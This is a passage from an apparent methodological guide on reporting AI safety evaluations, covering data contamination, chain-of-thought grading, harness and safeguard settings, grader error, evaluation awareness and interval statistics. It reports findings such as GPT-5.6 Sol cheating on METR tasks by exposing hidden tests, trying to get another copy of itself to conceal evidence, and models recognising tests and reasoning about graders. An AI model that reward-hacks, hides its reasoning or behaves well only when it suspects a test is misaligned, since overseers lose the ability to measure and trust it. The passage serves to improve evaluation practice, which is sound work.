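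The tester joins all the items into one text in the published order and has the model compute how probable it finds that text. The tester then shuffles the items $m$ times and has the model do the same for each shuffled version. If the model finds $k$ of the shuffled versions more probable than the published order, the result is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{m + 1}.$$

A small $p$ means that the model assigns the published order a higher probability than chance would explain. With 100 shuffles, $p$ cannot fall below 1/101, or about 0.01, and stronger evidence requires many more shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a faster version. They split the benchmark into about 50 groups of neighbouring items, shuffle only within each group, and calculate how much more probable the published order is under the model than the average shuffled order. They then use a standard statistical test to check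 whether the average difference across the groups is above zero.

To test how sensitive the method is, they trained a small model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted ten test sets. The method detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times in the training data and missed all three that appeared once. In further runs, it became reliable at about four copies. They then applied it to four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of widespread contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, with a $p$ of 0.001. They treat even this result with caution because a $p$ that small is only just significant among some 30 tests.

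The test has several limits:

- The tester needs the probabilities the model assigns to a given text, so a company that returns only the model's answers can rule the test out.
- The test detects only verbatim copies in the published order. Paraphrases and translations escape it, and so would a copy that the developer had shuffled before training.
- Some benchmarks have a natural order, for example because their items are numbered, and a model may prefer that order without having seen the file. Oren and colleagues suspected this of at least 14 of the 57 parts of MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge.
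- A high $p$ does not prove that the data was clean, as the single copies in the experiment showed.

Many safety tests generate a new scenario for each run and have no published order, so readers depend on what the developer discloses.

### How many developers report overlap

Zhang and colleagues posted their survey in 2024 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They searched 30 developers' documents for information about overlap between the training data of the developers' flagship models and the public benchmarks on which the developers reported results. A model passed if its training data was public, or if the developer gave meaningful overlap figures and explained how it had calculated them.

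Nine of the 30 developers passed. Four had made their training data public, and the other five had published an analysis. Three of the nine released their information only after Zhang and colleagues contacted them. Google failed because it described its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro in too little detail, and the other 20 had published no analysis. The standard was fairly low, since the survey did not judge the quality of the methods or require figures for every benchmark. OpenAI passed with figures for six of GPT-4's eight benchmarks, and Alibaba passed with figures for eight of Qwen2's 14.

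Zhang and colleagues also wrote a script that any developer could run on its own data, which would have made the figures comparable. Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, ran it on 27 test sets and found some overlap in 13. Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others adopted it, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to a lack of incentives.

Practice since then has been uneven, even within one company. Anthropic failed the survey because it had published no analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its later card for Claude Opus 4.5 has about three pages on its filters and their failures. The survey's rules accept thorough filtering in place of a figure, but this card would be a borderline case because Anthropic admits that some test items got through and does not say how many. The Claude Opus 4.6 card, published three months later, covers the subject in less than a page,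 and the cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have no section on it.

EU law now requires training summaries, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, but these do not fill this gap because a reader can't work out a clean score for any particular test from a list of sources.

### Practising the test task

A model can gain an advantage on a test even if no test items leak into its training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses the phrase "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the tests during training. For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose among data mixtures by their effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider this cheating, since developers want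 their models to be good at such tasks. But it makes comparisons between models misleading when some developers do much more of it than others.

They compared 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

where $A$ is the model's accuracy, $C$ is the computing power that went into its training, $c_e$ is the level of $\log C$ at which models begin to beat guessing, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $\alpha$ measures how quickly accuracy rises with computing power. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computing power. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

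The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, whose advantage shrank to about half a point on each test. Models trained with more computing power still scored higher afterward, so the extra training had not simply raised all the models to the same maximum score.

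Leaked items could also have produced the original gap, but another experiment makes this unlikely. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no advantage when the researchers scored each model by which answer it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D, the newer models were 11 to 12 points ahead. Memorised items should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had apparently had more training on multiple choice.

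Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same practice before comparing them. This works well for measuring ability, because it shows what each model can do once it is familiar with the task. It is much less suitable for safety tests, because they measure how a model behaves as customers receive it, and extra training on safety scenarios would change that behaviour. In the invented example, an outside laboratory could train both models on Developer A's familiar scenario families, after which both might fail in 1% of runs. The headline figures would then match, but a reader would still not know how either model behaves in new situations. Outsiders also often lack the access needed to fine-tune a company's model. In safety reports, the developer therefore has to say what the model practised.

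### Scenario families and training environments

The writer should list the families that appeared in safety training, mark those that also appear in the tests, and report results separately for the two groups. Without this information, a reader can't tell a model that has become more careful in general from one that has learned a particular kind of test. Kutasov and colleagues produced both kinds of model by training Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets, and the two did about equally well on the original tests. A developer can name the families without revealing any training examples, which should address some of the usual reasons for secrecy.

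Training outside the safety programme can also resemble a test. Reinforcement learning for coding or office work may include tasks with a forbidden shortcut or a blocked website, and the grader may reward or punish a model that goes around the obstacle. Unless the writer identifies these environments, a reader won't know whether the model had already learned which behaviour the grader rewarded in that situation. One way to find them is to summarise the structure of each test in a line (the model's goal, the obstacle, the temptation and what counts as failure) and search the list of environments for the same structure.

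OpenAI's clarification about Astra's shortcut test is a good example of how to disclose training conditions. OpenAI said that it had not trained the model for the test, but also mentioned that it had penalized cheating in other tasks, which was the part of the model's training most similar to the test.

Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as "a general-purpose model not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributes its hacking ability to general improvement. This helps readers interpret the hacking scores, but "specifically" excludes only training aimed at hacking. Ordinary programming tasks may also teach a model to find faults in code, and readers don't learn how many did.

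Other passages give much less detail. Anthropic introduces the training data for Claude Fable 5.1 as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet", together with public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models. The synthetic data could include thousands of scenarios like those in the safety tests, or none. Anthropic had described Opus 5's data in almost the same words five weeks earlier, so comparing the two descriptions won't show how the models' training differed.

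Later in the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reviews the training data in about seven pages, including sections on computer-use environments and on lying and reward hacking (earning a reward by means the designers did not intend). The equivalent section for Opus 5 was about three pages long. A developer that has done such a review already has much of what it needs to list the training environments that resemble the tests.

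A model may notice that a safety test resembles its training. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section titled "Suspicion of being evaluated in training environments". According to OpenAI, several leading models have reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader would reward, without special prompting. A model that has learned to look for a grader may behave well wherever it suspects one, including in training tasks and safety tests. The writer should therefore describe what the graders rewarded as well as what the tasks were about.

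### Whether the reward process saw the model's reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Testers read it for signs that the model is being deceptive or suspects it is being tested. This works only as long as the model has no incentive to hide such thoughts. If the reasoning is scored during training, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while continuing to misbehave. A reader who doesn't know whether the reasoning was scored can't tell whether a model with clean reasoning has good intentions or has learned to hide bad ones.

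Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid training against the chain of thought, and both have done it by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward process. It affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 had already disclosed a separate, smaller error of the same kind that occurred near the end of that model's training. That account was honest but turned out to be incomplete.

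OpenAI built an automated system to detect accidental grading of models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, and found that this had happened with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI studied the effects and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have made the models' reasoning substantially harder to monitor, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

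Given this record, "we do not grade chains of thought" is too weak for a report because it describes only a policy. The report should say how the developer checked that the policy was followed, what share of training episodes the check covered, and what it found. If any chains of thought were exposed to grading, the report should also say which tasks were affected. An error in 8% of episodes may have little effect if those episodes are random, but they could include every task in which the model had a chance to deceive someone.

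### Which checkpoint the developer tested

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints or snapshots, during training and often test several of them. A model's behaviour can change between a test and the end of training. If the report does not identify the checkpoint tested, a reader can't tell whether a result applies to the released model or only to an earlier version.

Anthropic found that some snapshots of Claude Opus 4.5 did better on tests related to weapons, and others on hacking or autonomous work. For many dangerous abilities, it reported the highest score from any snapshot. This is cautious when testing ability. If three snapshots score 40%, 55% and 50% on a weapons test and the company releases the last, reporting 55% slightly overstates the danger. When testing behaviour, reporting the safest result understates the danger. If the same snapshots behave harmfully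 in 3%, 1% and 4% of runs and the company reports 1%, the released model behaves harmfully four times as often as reported.

Anthropic tested the final snapshot by default for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. This default is sensible as long as the writer marks every exception next to the result. Exceptions are most likely in work by outside testers. For Fable 5.1, these testers received different iterations of the model, some with harmlessness training and some without.

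### A specimen entry

Developer A from the invented example could cover all of this in half a page. The figures here are also invented.

| Item | What Developer A could write |
|---|---|
| Data cut-off | Web data to March 2026; safety training data to June 2026 |
| Overlap with test items | Matching runs of 13 tokens against all stages of training flagged 12 of 1,000 items. The failure rate is 1.0% with or without them. A language model's search for paraphrases found none. |
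| Scenario families | All test items come from six families that we also used in safety training. We did not test other families. |
| Similar environments | In 4 of our 60 environments the model could take a forbidden shortcut, as it can in the tests. The grader penalised it for doing so. |
| Reasoning and reward | We scanned all training episodes. The grader saw the model's reasoning in 0.3% of them, all in coding tasks. |
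| Checkpoint | The released version, for every test |

A customer who read the row on scenario families would know not to rely on the 1% figure for unfamiliar tasks, and could, before buying, ask Developer A to test some.

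## Describing the test conditions

A customer can learn from Developer A's specimen entry what the model practised in training, but not how the company arrived at its 1%. The writer also has to record the test conditions, preferably while colleagues are still building the test, because they may have forgotten a discarded prompt or a changed time limit by the time the report is due. The fields below are in roughly the order in which testers choose the conditions.

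| Field | What the writer should state |
|---|---|
| Model and reasoning setting | Exact version, the company serving it, reasoning effort and temperature |
| Safeguards | Each protection, inside or outside the model, and whether it was on |
| Prompts and harness | Full instructions, and what the model could remember between steps |
| Tools and network access | What the model could use and reach, and what its instructions allowed |
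| Limits | Tokens, time and money per run, and how a run that hit a limit counted |
| Elicitation | What the testers tried, on which items, and what they dropped |
| Items and attempts | Number of different items, runs per item, and how runs combine into a score |
| Grader | Who or what graded, and how often it erred in each direction |
| Exclusions | Which runs the testers removed or reclassified, and the score without that step |
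| Evaluation awareness | How often the model voiced a suspicion of being tested, and its behaviour in those runs |
| Uncertainty | An interval, and the set of items it covers |

McCaslin et al. and NIST already ask for many of these fields for capability tests. Some fields, such as limits and graders, can mislead in different ways in behaviour tests.

### Model version and reasoning setting

A product name is not enough to identify a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that two companies serving the same model may deliver materially different capabilities, for example because one accepts shorter inputs or stores the model's numbers less precisely. It advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap. Even with the temperature set to zero, a model's answers are not fully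 repeatable, because the provider's computers introduce some variation.

Reasoning effort can matter more than the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. Players score higher when they need fewer actions compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, gives Astra's scores and total costs at six effort settings. Each column is for a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test.

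| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

A writer should give the result for every reasoning effort setting tested, or state which one the team chose before it saw any results. On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, so a reader can't estimate a missing result from the results at nearby settings. On the other harness, reasoning effort made almost no difference.

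### Safeguards on or off

Testing a model with its safeguards on measures a different risk from testing it with them off. Suppose a developer asks its model 200 dangerous chemistry questions, and the model gives usable answers to 120 (60%) with all safeguards off and to 6 (3%) with all of them on. The first rate estimates how often someone could get a usable answer after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards, while the second estimates how often a customer would get one by asking plainly.

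In this invented case, the protections stopped 114 of 120 usable answers, or 95%. That figure is weak evidence of how they would perform against a determined attacker, who would reword a question until something worked. It also does not show which protection was responsible. If the developer added a run with refusal training on and the outside classifiers off, readers could judge how much each contributes.

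This field is easy to omit, as OpenAI's launch post for Astra shows. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and that Astra did so in 0% of cases. The sentence includes the safeguard setting for Sol but not for Astra. If Astra had its production safeguards on, some of the improvement could have come from software outside the model. OpenAI's system card puts Sol at 55.4% on what appears to be the same test, and a reader would need the conditions behind both Sol figures to explain the difference.

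Outside testers sometimes get access to more than one version of a model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual protections. METR's headline estimates do not distinguish between the two. A team with both versions should run the same items on each, score them the same way, and report the results side by side.

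### Prompts and harness

Astra's best scores on the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, came out on the same day. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much in these games. OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept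 the reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect in its own runs with Astra.

ARC Prize keeps both harnesses because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so it is better for ranking the models. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what customers use. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the stronger harness is usually more informative, since a malicious customer can use the developer's features too. A company that tested only with a generic harness might conclude that its model was far below a danger threshold when the model had already passed it.

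Omitting the harness from a report can badly mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. Astra's two scores also differ in effort setting, because it scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. At maximum effort, its score on the other harness was 98.6%.

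The harness can also affect how a model behaves. METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats. A report on behaviour should therefore print the full instructions the model received. If publishing them would spoil the test, the writer can print one complete example and describe how the others differ from it.

### Tools, network access and limits

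ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code on an isolated computer. Astra built a new set of tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare it with its human results, since the human players had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. It also reports seeing no evidence that Astra tried to break out of the isolated computer. Any report on a test where the model can run code should either state that no such evidence was seen or describe what the model tried.

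The writer has to state both what network access was technically possible and what the instructions allowed. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, Astra's malicious actions almost disappeared when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Readers could not have identified the cause of that drop from a description of the technical set-up alone.

A model with web search may find the answers to a public benchmark online. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) offers a good design for measuring how search affects results on safety benchmarks. The researchers ran the same prompts several times under each search condition and used a statistical model to separate the effect of search from variation between runs.

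Limits on tokens, time and money can end a run before it shows what the model can do. If ARC Prize had capped spending at $20,000 per setting, no Standard run would have finished, while four of the six Provider Adapter runs would have. The cheapest Standard run used the most reasoning, so a cap would not necessarily have favoured settings with less reasoning. The unit of a limit also matters. OpenAI's version of the harness had a limit of 175,000 tokens, while the official one had a limit of 175,000 characters. These limits are nearly the same in these games, because most of the text is grids in which each character is one token, but in ordinary English a token is several characters long.

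In tests of behaviour, a tight limit on the length of each run tends to make a model look safer. Suppose a model usually tries honest methods for an hour before taking a forbidden shortcut. If the testers stop each run after 40 minutes and count every unfinished run as safe, they will report a shortcut rate near zero. The writer should state how many runs hit a limit and show how the result changes when those runs are excluded.

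### Elicitation effort

A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. The Network asks evaluators to record each change they make to prompts or settings, including settings they later dropped, with the reason for the change and its effect on the results. It suggests looking closely at the model's responses to two to five items before any tuning begins. It also considers it good practice to write down and approve the experiments before the team gets access to the model.

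A report can summarize the test conditions by stating how many prompts and harnesses the team tried, how many working days it spent, and whether it did any extra training. OpenAI's investigation of Sol shows why these details matter. The description "We tested with the official harness" was accurate, but the test missed most of what the model could do.

In tests of behaviour, testers often look for situations that bring out the worst in a model, so the writer should state how the team selected the published scenarios. If the team wrote 200 and kept the five where the model behaved worst, the failure rate in those five will be far above the typical rate. The rate will be too low if the team dropped scenarios in which an earlier version had failed and the developer had not yet found a fix.

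### Number of items and attempts

A report needs to state both the number of scenarios and the number of runs per scenario, because "we ran 1,000 tests" could mean 1,000 scenarios run once each or ten scenarios run 100 times each. Researchers at Princeton University ran each task five times and warn that a single run can considerably overestimate or underestimate what an agent can do.

The writer also has to explain how the attempts combine. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each try and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

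$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* is a recent example of an ambiguous test description. The testing company Gray Swan tried 15 different attacks that hide malicious instructions in material a model reads. UA.News puts the "probability of compromise across 15 different attacks" at 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. This could mean the average success rate of the attacks or the chance that at least one of the 15 works. If it means the latter, and the attacks were independent and equally strong, a single attack would succeed about 17% of the time against the Nvidia model and less than 0.2% of the time against Google's.

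Reporting the number of runs matters most when the result is zero failures. If the runs are independent, zero failures in $n$ runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. The true rate could be as high as about 3% after 100 runs without a failure, or 0.1% after 3,000.

### The grader and its agreement with humans

Most large tests use a language model to grade the transcripts. The Network wants evaluators to check this grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests using several graders or several versions of the scoring guide. Reports often give the result of this check as a single agreement figure, which can hide a serious error when the behaviour is rare.

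Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 1% of runs. The grader catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will then report a rate of

$$0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 2.88\%,$$

nearly three times the true rate, although it agrees with human graders on about 98% of transcripts. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with them on 99%. The writer should therefore give the share of harmful runs the grader missed and the share of harmless runs it flagged. A random sample of 500 transcripts would contain only about five harmful ones, too few to measure the misses, so the human graders should also read extra transcripts from the scenarios where harm is most likely.

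A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. Researchers at Princeton University found that grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, marked some correct answers as wrong, so agents that had been sure of those answers looked overconfident. Nearly every agent predicted its own success more accurately on a subset of tasks without the known errors.

Some tasks have no answer key. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks, such as designing a new AI evaluation, and that METR's employees judged none of the models' designs useful. A result like this depends on the judges' standards, so a writer should describe who the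 judges were, what they counted as useful and whether they knew which designs came from a model.

### Exclusions and the treatment of cheating

Testers often have to decide what to do with runs that went wrong, and they may drop those in which the software crashed. This is harmless if the crashes were random, but if the model caused some of them by tampering with the test software, the testers have removed the runs that matter to readers concerned about safety.

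METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much one such decision can change a result. METR reports a *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR's method fits a curve to the successes and failures:

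$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t = h$, the formula gives one half. For a strong model that completes nearly all the short tasks, the estimate of $h$ depends heavily on a few long ones.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested on its standard harness. It counts as cheating any exploitation of a bug in the test environment and any strategy the task forbids. In some submissions, Sol included code that would reveal the hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

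| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The usual rule, which counts cheating runs as failures, measures what a model achieves within the rules. It may underestimate the model's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a way to cheat. Counting the runs as successes treats a stolen answer as equal to one the model worked out. Leaving them out gave METR no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

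METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know that METR's conclusion rested on other evidence. Writers in this position should give the cheating rate, the score under each rule and the evidence for their conclusion.

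The rule for classifying cheating runs affects some models' scores much more than others'. UA.News reports that in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. On tests like these, reclassifying the cheating runs could change Astra's score by less than one percentage point and Gemini's by more than 60.

### Evaluation awareness

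Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It counts as a test condition because it can change the result and the tester partly controls it, through cues such as a fictional company name or an implausibly convenient temptation. The Network regards it as a threat to external validity, since real use is unlikely to contain the same cues.

Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading the model's written reasoning, or having another model read it, and counting the runs in which the model says it may be in a test. The writer should report what counted as such a remark, how well the automated reader agreed with people, and whether it saw the full reasoning or a summary. METR, for example, had access to Sol's raw reasoning and saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. The writer should also give the reasoning setting alongside the result, because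 a model that writes more has more chances to mention a test. Apollo Research's 50.6% figure for Astra, for example, came from the highest reasoning setting.

A rate like that makes good behaviour hard to interpret. Suppose a model voices suspicion in 500 of 1,000 runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 20 of the other 500. The overall misbehaviour rate is 2%, while the rate in runs without voiced suspicion is 4%, which is probably a better guide to real use.

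Even the 4% may be too low. The Network notes that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers do not yet have an established way to measure this. If the model silently recognised the test in 250 of the remaining 500 runs and did not fail in any of them, all 20 failures would have come from the other 250. The failure rate in those runs would be 8%, four times the headline rate.

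Comparing runs where a model voices suspicion of being tested with runs where it doesn't is not a controlled experiment, because the model may voice suspicion mostly in the crudest scenarios, which may also be the ones where misbehaviour is least tempting. To separate the effect of awareness from that of the scenario, testers can write two versions of each scenario, one with the obvious cues and one without, and report the awareness rate and failure rate for each. Awareness can also raise the failure rate, since a model that takes a hacking task for an exercise may attack a target it would leave alone if it thought the target was real.

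A falling rate of bad behaviour does not always mean that models are becoming safer. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's faults, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour, were overt enough for OpenAI to catch and report. In some of the incidents OpenAI described to METR, Sol had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR would become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. It argues that an ordinary test before release cannot rule this out, and that outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

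### Uncertainty and the items behind a score

A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about a particular quantity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the particular items in a benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on all the potential items similar to those. The two estimates may be almost the same, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the testers could have picked other items.

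The same distinction applies to a failure rate. Suppose a test has $n$ scenarios with $m$ runs each, and the model fails in scenario $i$ with probability $p_i$. Let $W$ be the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures how unpredictable the model is within a scenario, and $B$ the variance of $p_i$ from one scenario to another. The standard errors are then

$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{nm}}, \qquad SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nm}}.$$

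More runs per scenario shrink $W/nm$ but leave $B/n$ untouched. In an invented test of 100 scenarios, a model fails half the time in 20 of them and never in the other 80. Its failure rate is 10%, $W$ is 0.05 and $B$ is 0.04. The 95% intervals are approximately as follows:

| Runs per scenario | Total runs | These 100 scenarios | All similar scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% ± 4.4 points | 10% ± 5.9 points |
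| 10 | 1,000 | 10% ± 1.4 points | 10% ± 4.2 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10% ± 0.4 points | 10% ± 3.9 points |

The last 9,000 runs add very little information about similar scenarios. Running 1,000 different scenarios once each would give a margin of error of ±1.9 points with a tenth of the total runs. A common mistake is to treat 1,000 runs on 100 scenarios as 1,000 independent scenarios. This also gives ±1.9 points, which is less than half the correct margin.

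Keller and colleagues compared methods on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* summarizes the work and describes the results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The simplest method, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by $\sqrt{n}$, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider class of similar questions. A company could therefore truthfully report that its model beat a rival's on the benchmark without having good evidence that it would win on new questions of the same kind.

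Keller and colleagues favour generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. These models give narrower intervals but require extra assumptions, which the evaluator can partly check. They also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The tested systems averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table problems, they answered any given question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from one question to the next. In a safety test, failures concentrated in particular scenarios in this way would be easier to fix.

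The writer can report either quantity as long as they say which one it is. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) defines its target as accuracy over a fixed bank of questions, so its intervals do not cover new questions. Generalising to differently worded items, other task formats and real use is a separate and larger step, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains. The intervals also leave out the effect of the prompt and the grader. If a different wording would move the failure rate by five points, running 10,000 more tests with the original wording will not reveal that. The writer should therefore repeat at least part of the test with other wordings and another grader, and report those results too.

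## How the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP has companies report generalisation

Mobile-phone engineers already have a short, shared way to report how a learned system's test conditions relate to its training conditions. It comes from 3GPP, the Third Generation Partnership Project, through which seven standards organisations from Asia, Europe and North America write the specifications for mobile networks. These specifications let one company's phone work with another's base station. Phone makers, chip designers, equipment suppliers and network operators send engineers to 3GPP's working groups, which issue their specifications in numbered releases.

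In 2022 3GPP began to study whether machine learning could improve the radio link between phones and base stations. Juan Montojo, the Qualcomm engineer responsible for the study's report, wrote in *AI/ML for NR Air Interface* (2022) that the study would compare learned methods with conventional ones and compare results across companies. He expected 3GPP to leave model design to the companies. The working group therefore had no single model to test, and rivals have little reason to show each other their models or training data. Each company simulated its own model and submitted the results, which the report combines and attributes to a number of "sources".

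3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface* (2022) is numbered TR 38.843, and its first approved version, 18.0.0, came out in January 2024. "NR" stands for New Radio, 5G's radio technology. 3GPP's *R2 input to TR 38.843* (2023) is a late draft of the same report from November 2023, and the approved version may differ in places. The draft covers three uses of machine learning: sending measurements of the radio channel to the base station, choosing the best radio beam, and locating a phone.

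### Compressing a measurement of the radio channel

A base station with many antennas can aim its signal at a phone, but only if it knows how radio waves travel between them. Walls, cars and people reflect or block the waves, and the pattern changes as the phone moves. The phone therefore measures the channel and sends back a description, which takes up radio capacity. In the older method, the phone builds this description from a codebook, a fixed set of patterns that both sides know. The learned method uses two neural networks instead:

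1. The base station sends a signal that the phone knows in advance.
2. The phone works out from the received signal how the channel has changed it at each frequency and antenna.
3. A neural network in the phone compresses this measurement. The full measurement can take up about 150,000 bits, and the compressed version up to about 1,000.
4. A second neural network, in the base station, reconstructs the measurement from those bits.
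5. The base station uses the reconstruction to aim its signal.

Companies score the reconstruction mainly by its *squared generalised cosine similarity*, or SGCS. If $v_i$ is the true direction of the channel in frequency band $i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ the reconstructed one, then over $N$ bands

$$\text{SGCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|v_i^{H}\hat{v}_i|^2}{\|v_i\|^2\,\|\hat{v}_i\|^2}.$$

The superscript $H$ denotes the conjugate transpose, used because the entries are complex numbers. A score of 1 means that every reconstructed direction matches the true one exactly, and 0 means that each is at right angles to the true one.

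The two networks can discard more than 99% of the bits because they have learned which patterns are common in their training data. A pair trained on data from city streets may discard details that matter in an office.

### The three cases and fine-tuning

3GPP distinguishes scenarios, such as a city street or an office, from configurations, which are equipment settings such as bandwidth or antenna arrangement. It defines three cases based on how the test data relates to the training data, and treats fine-tuning separately.

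| | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Scenario A | Scenario A |
| Case 2 | Scenario A | A different scenario, B |
| Case 3 | A mix of several scenarios, including A and B | A single scenario from the mix, such as A or B |
| Fine-tuning (optional) | Scenario A, followed by an update on data from B | Scenario B |

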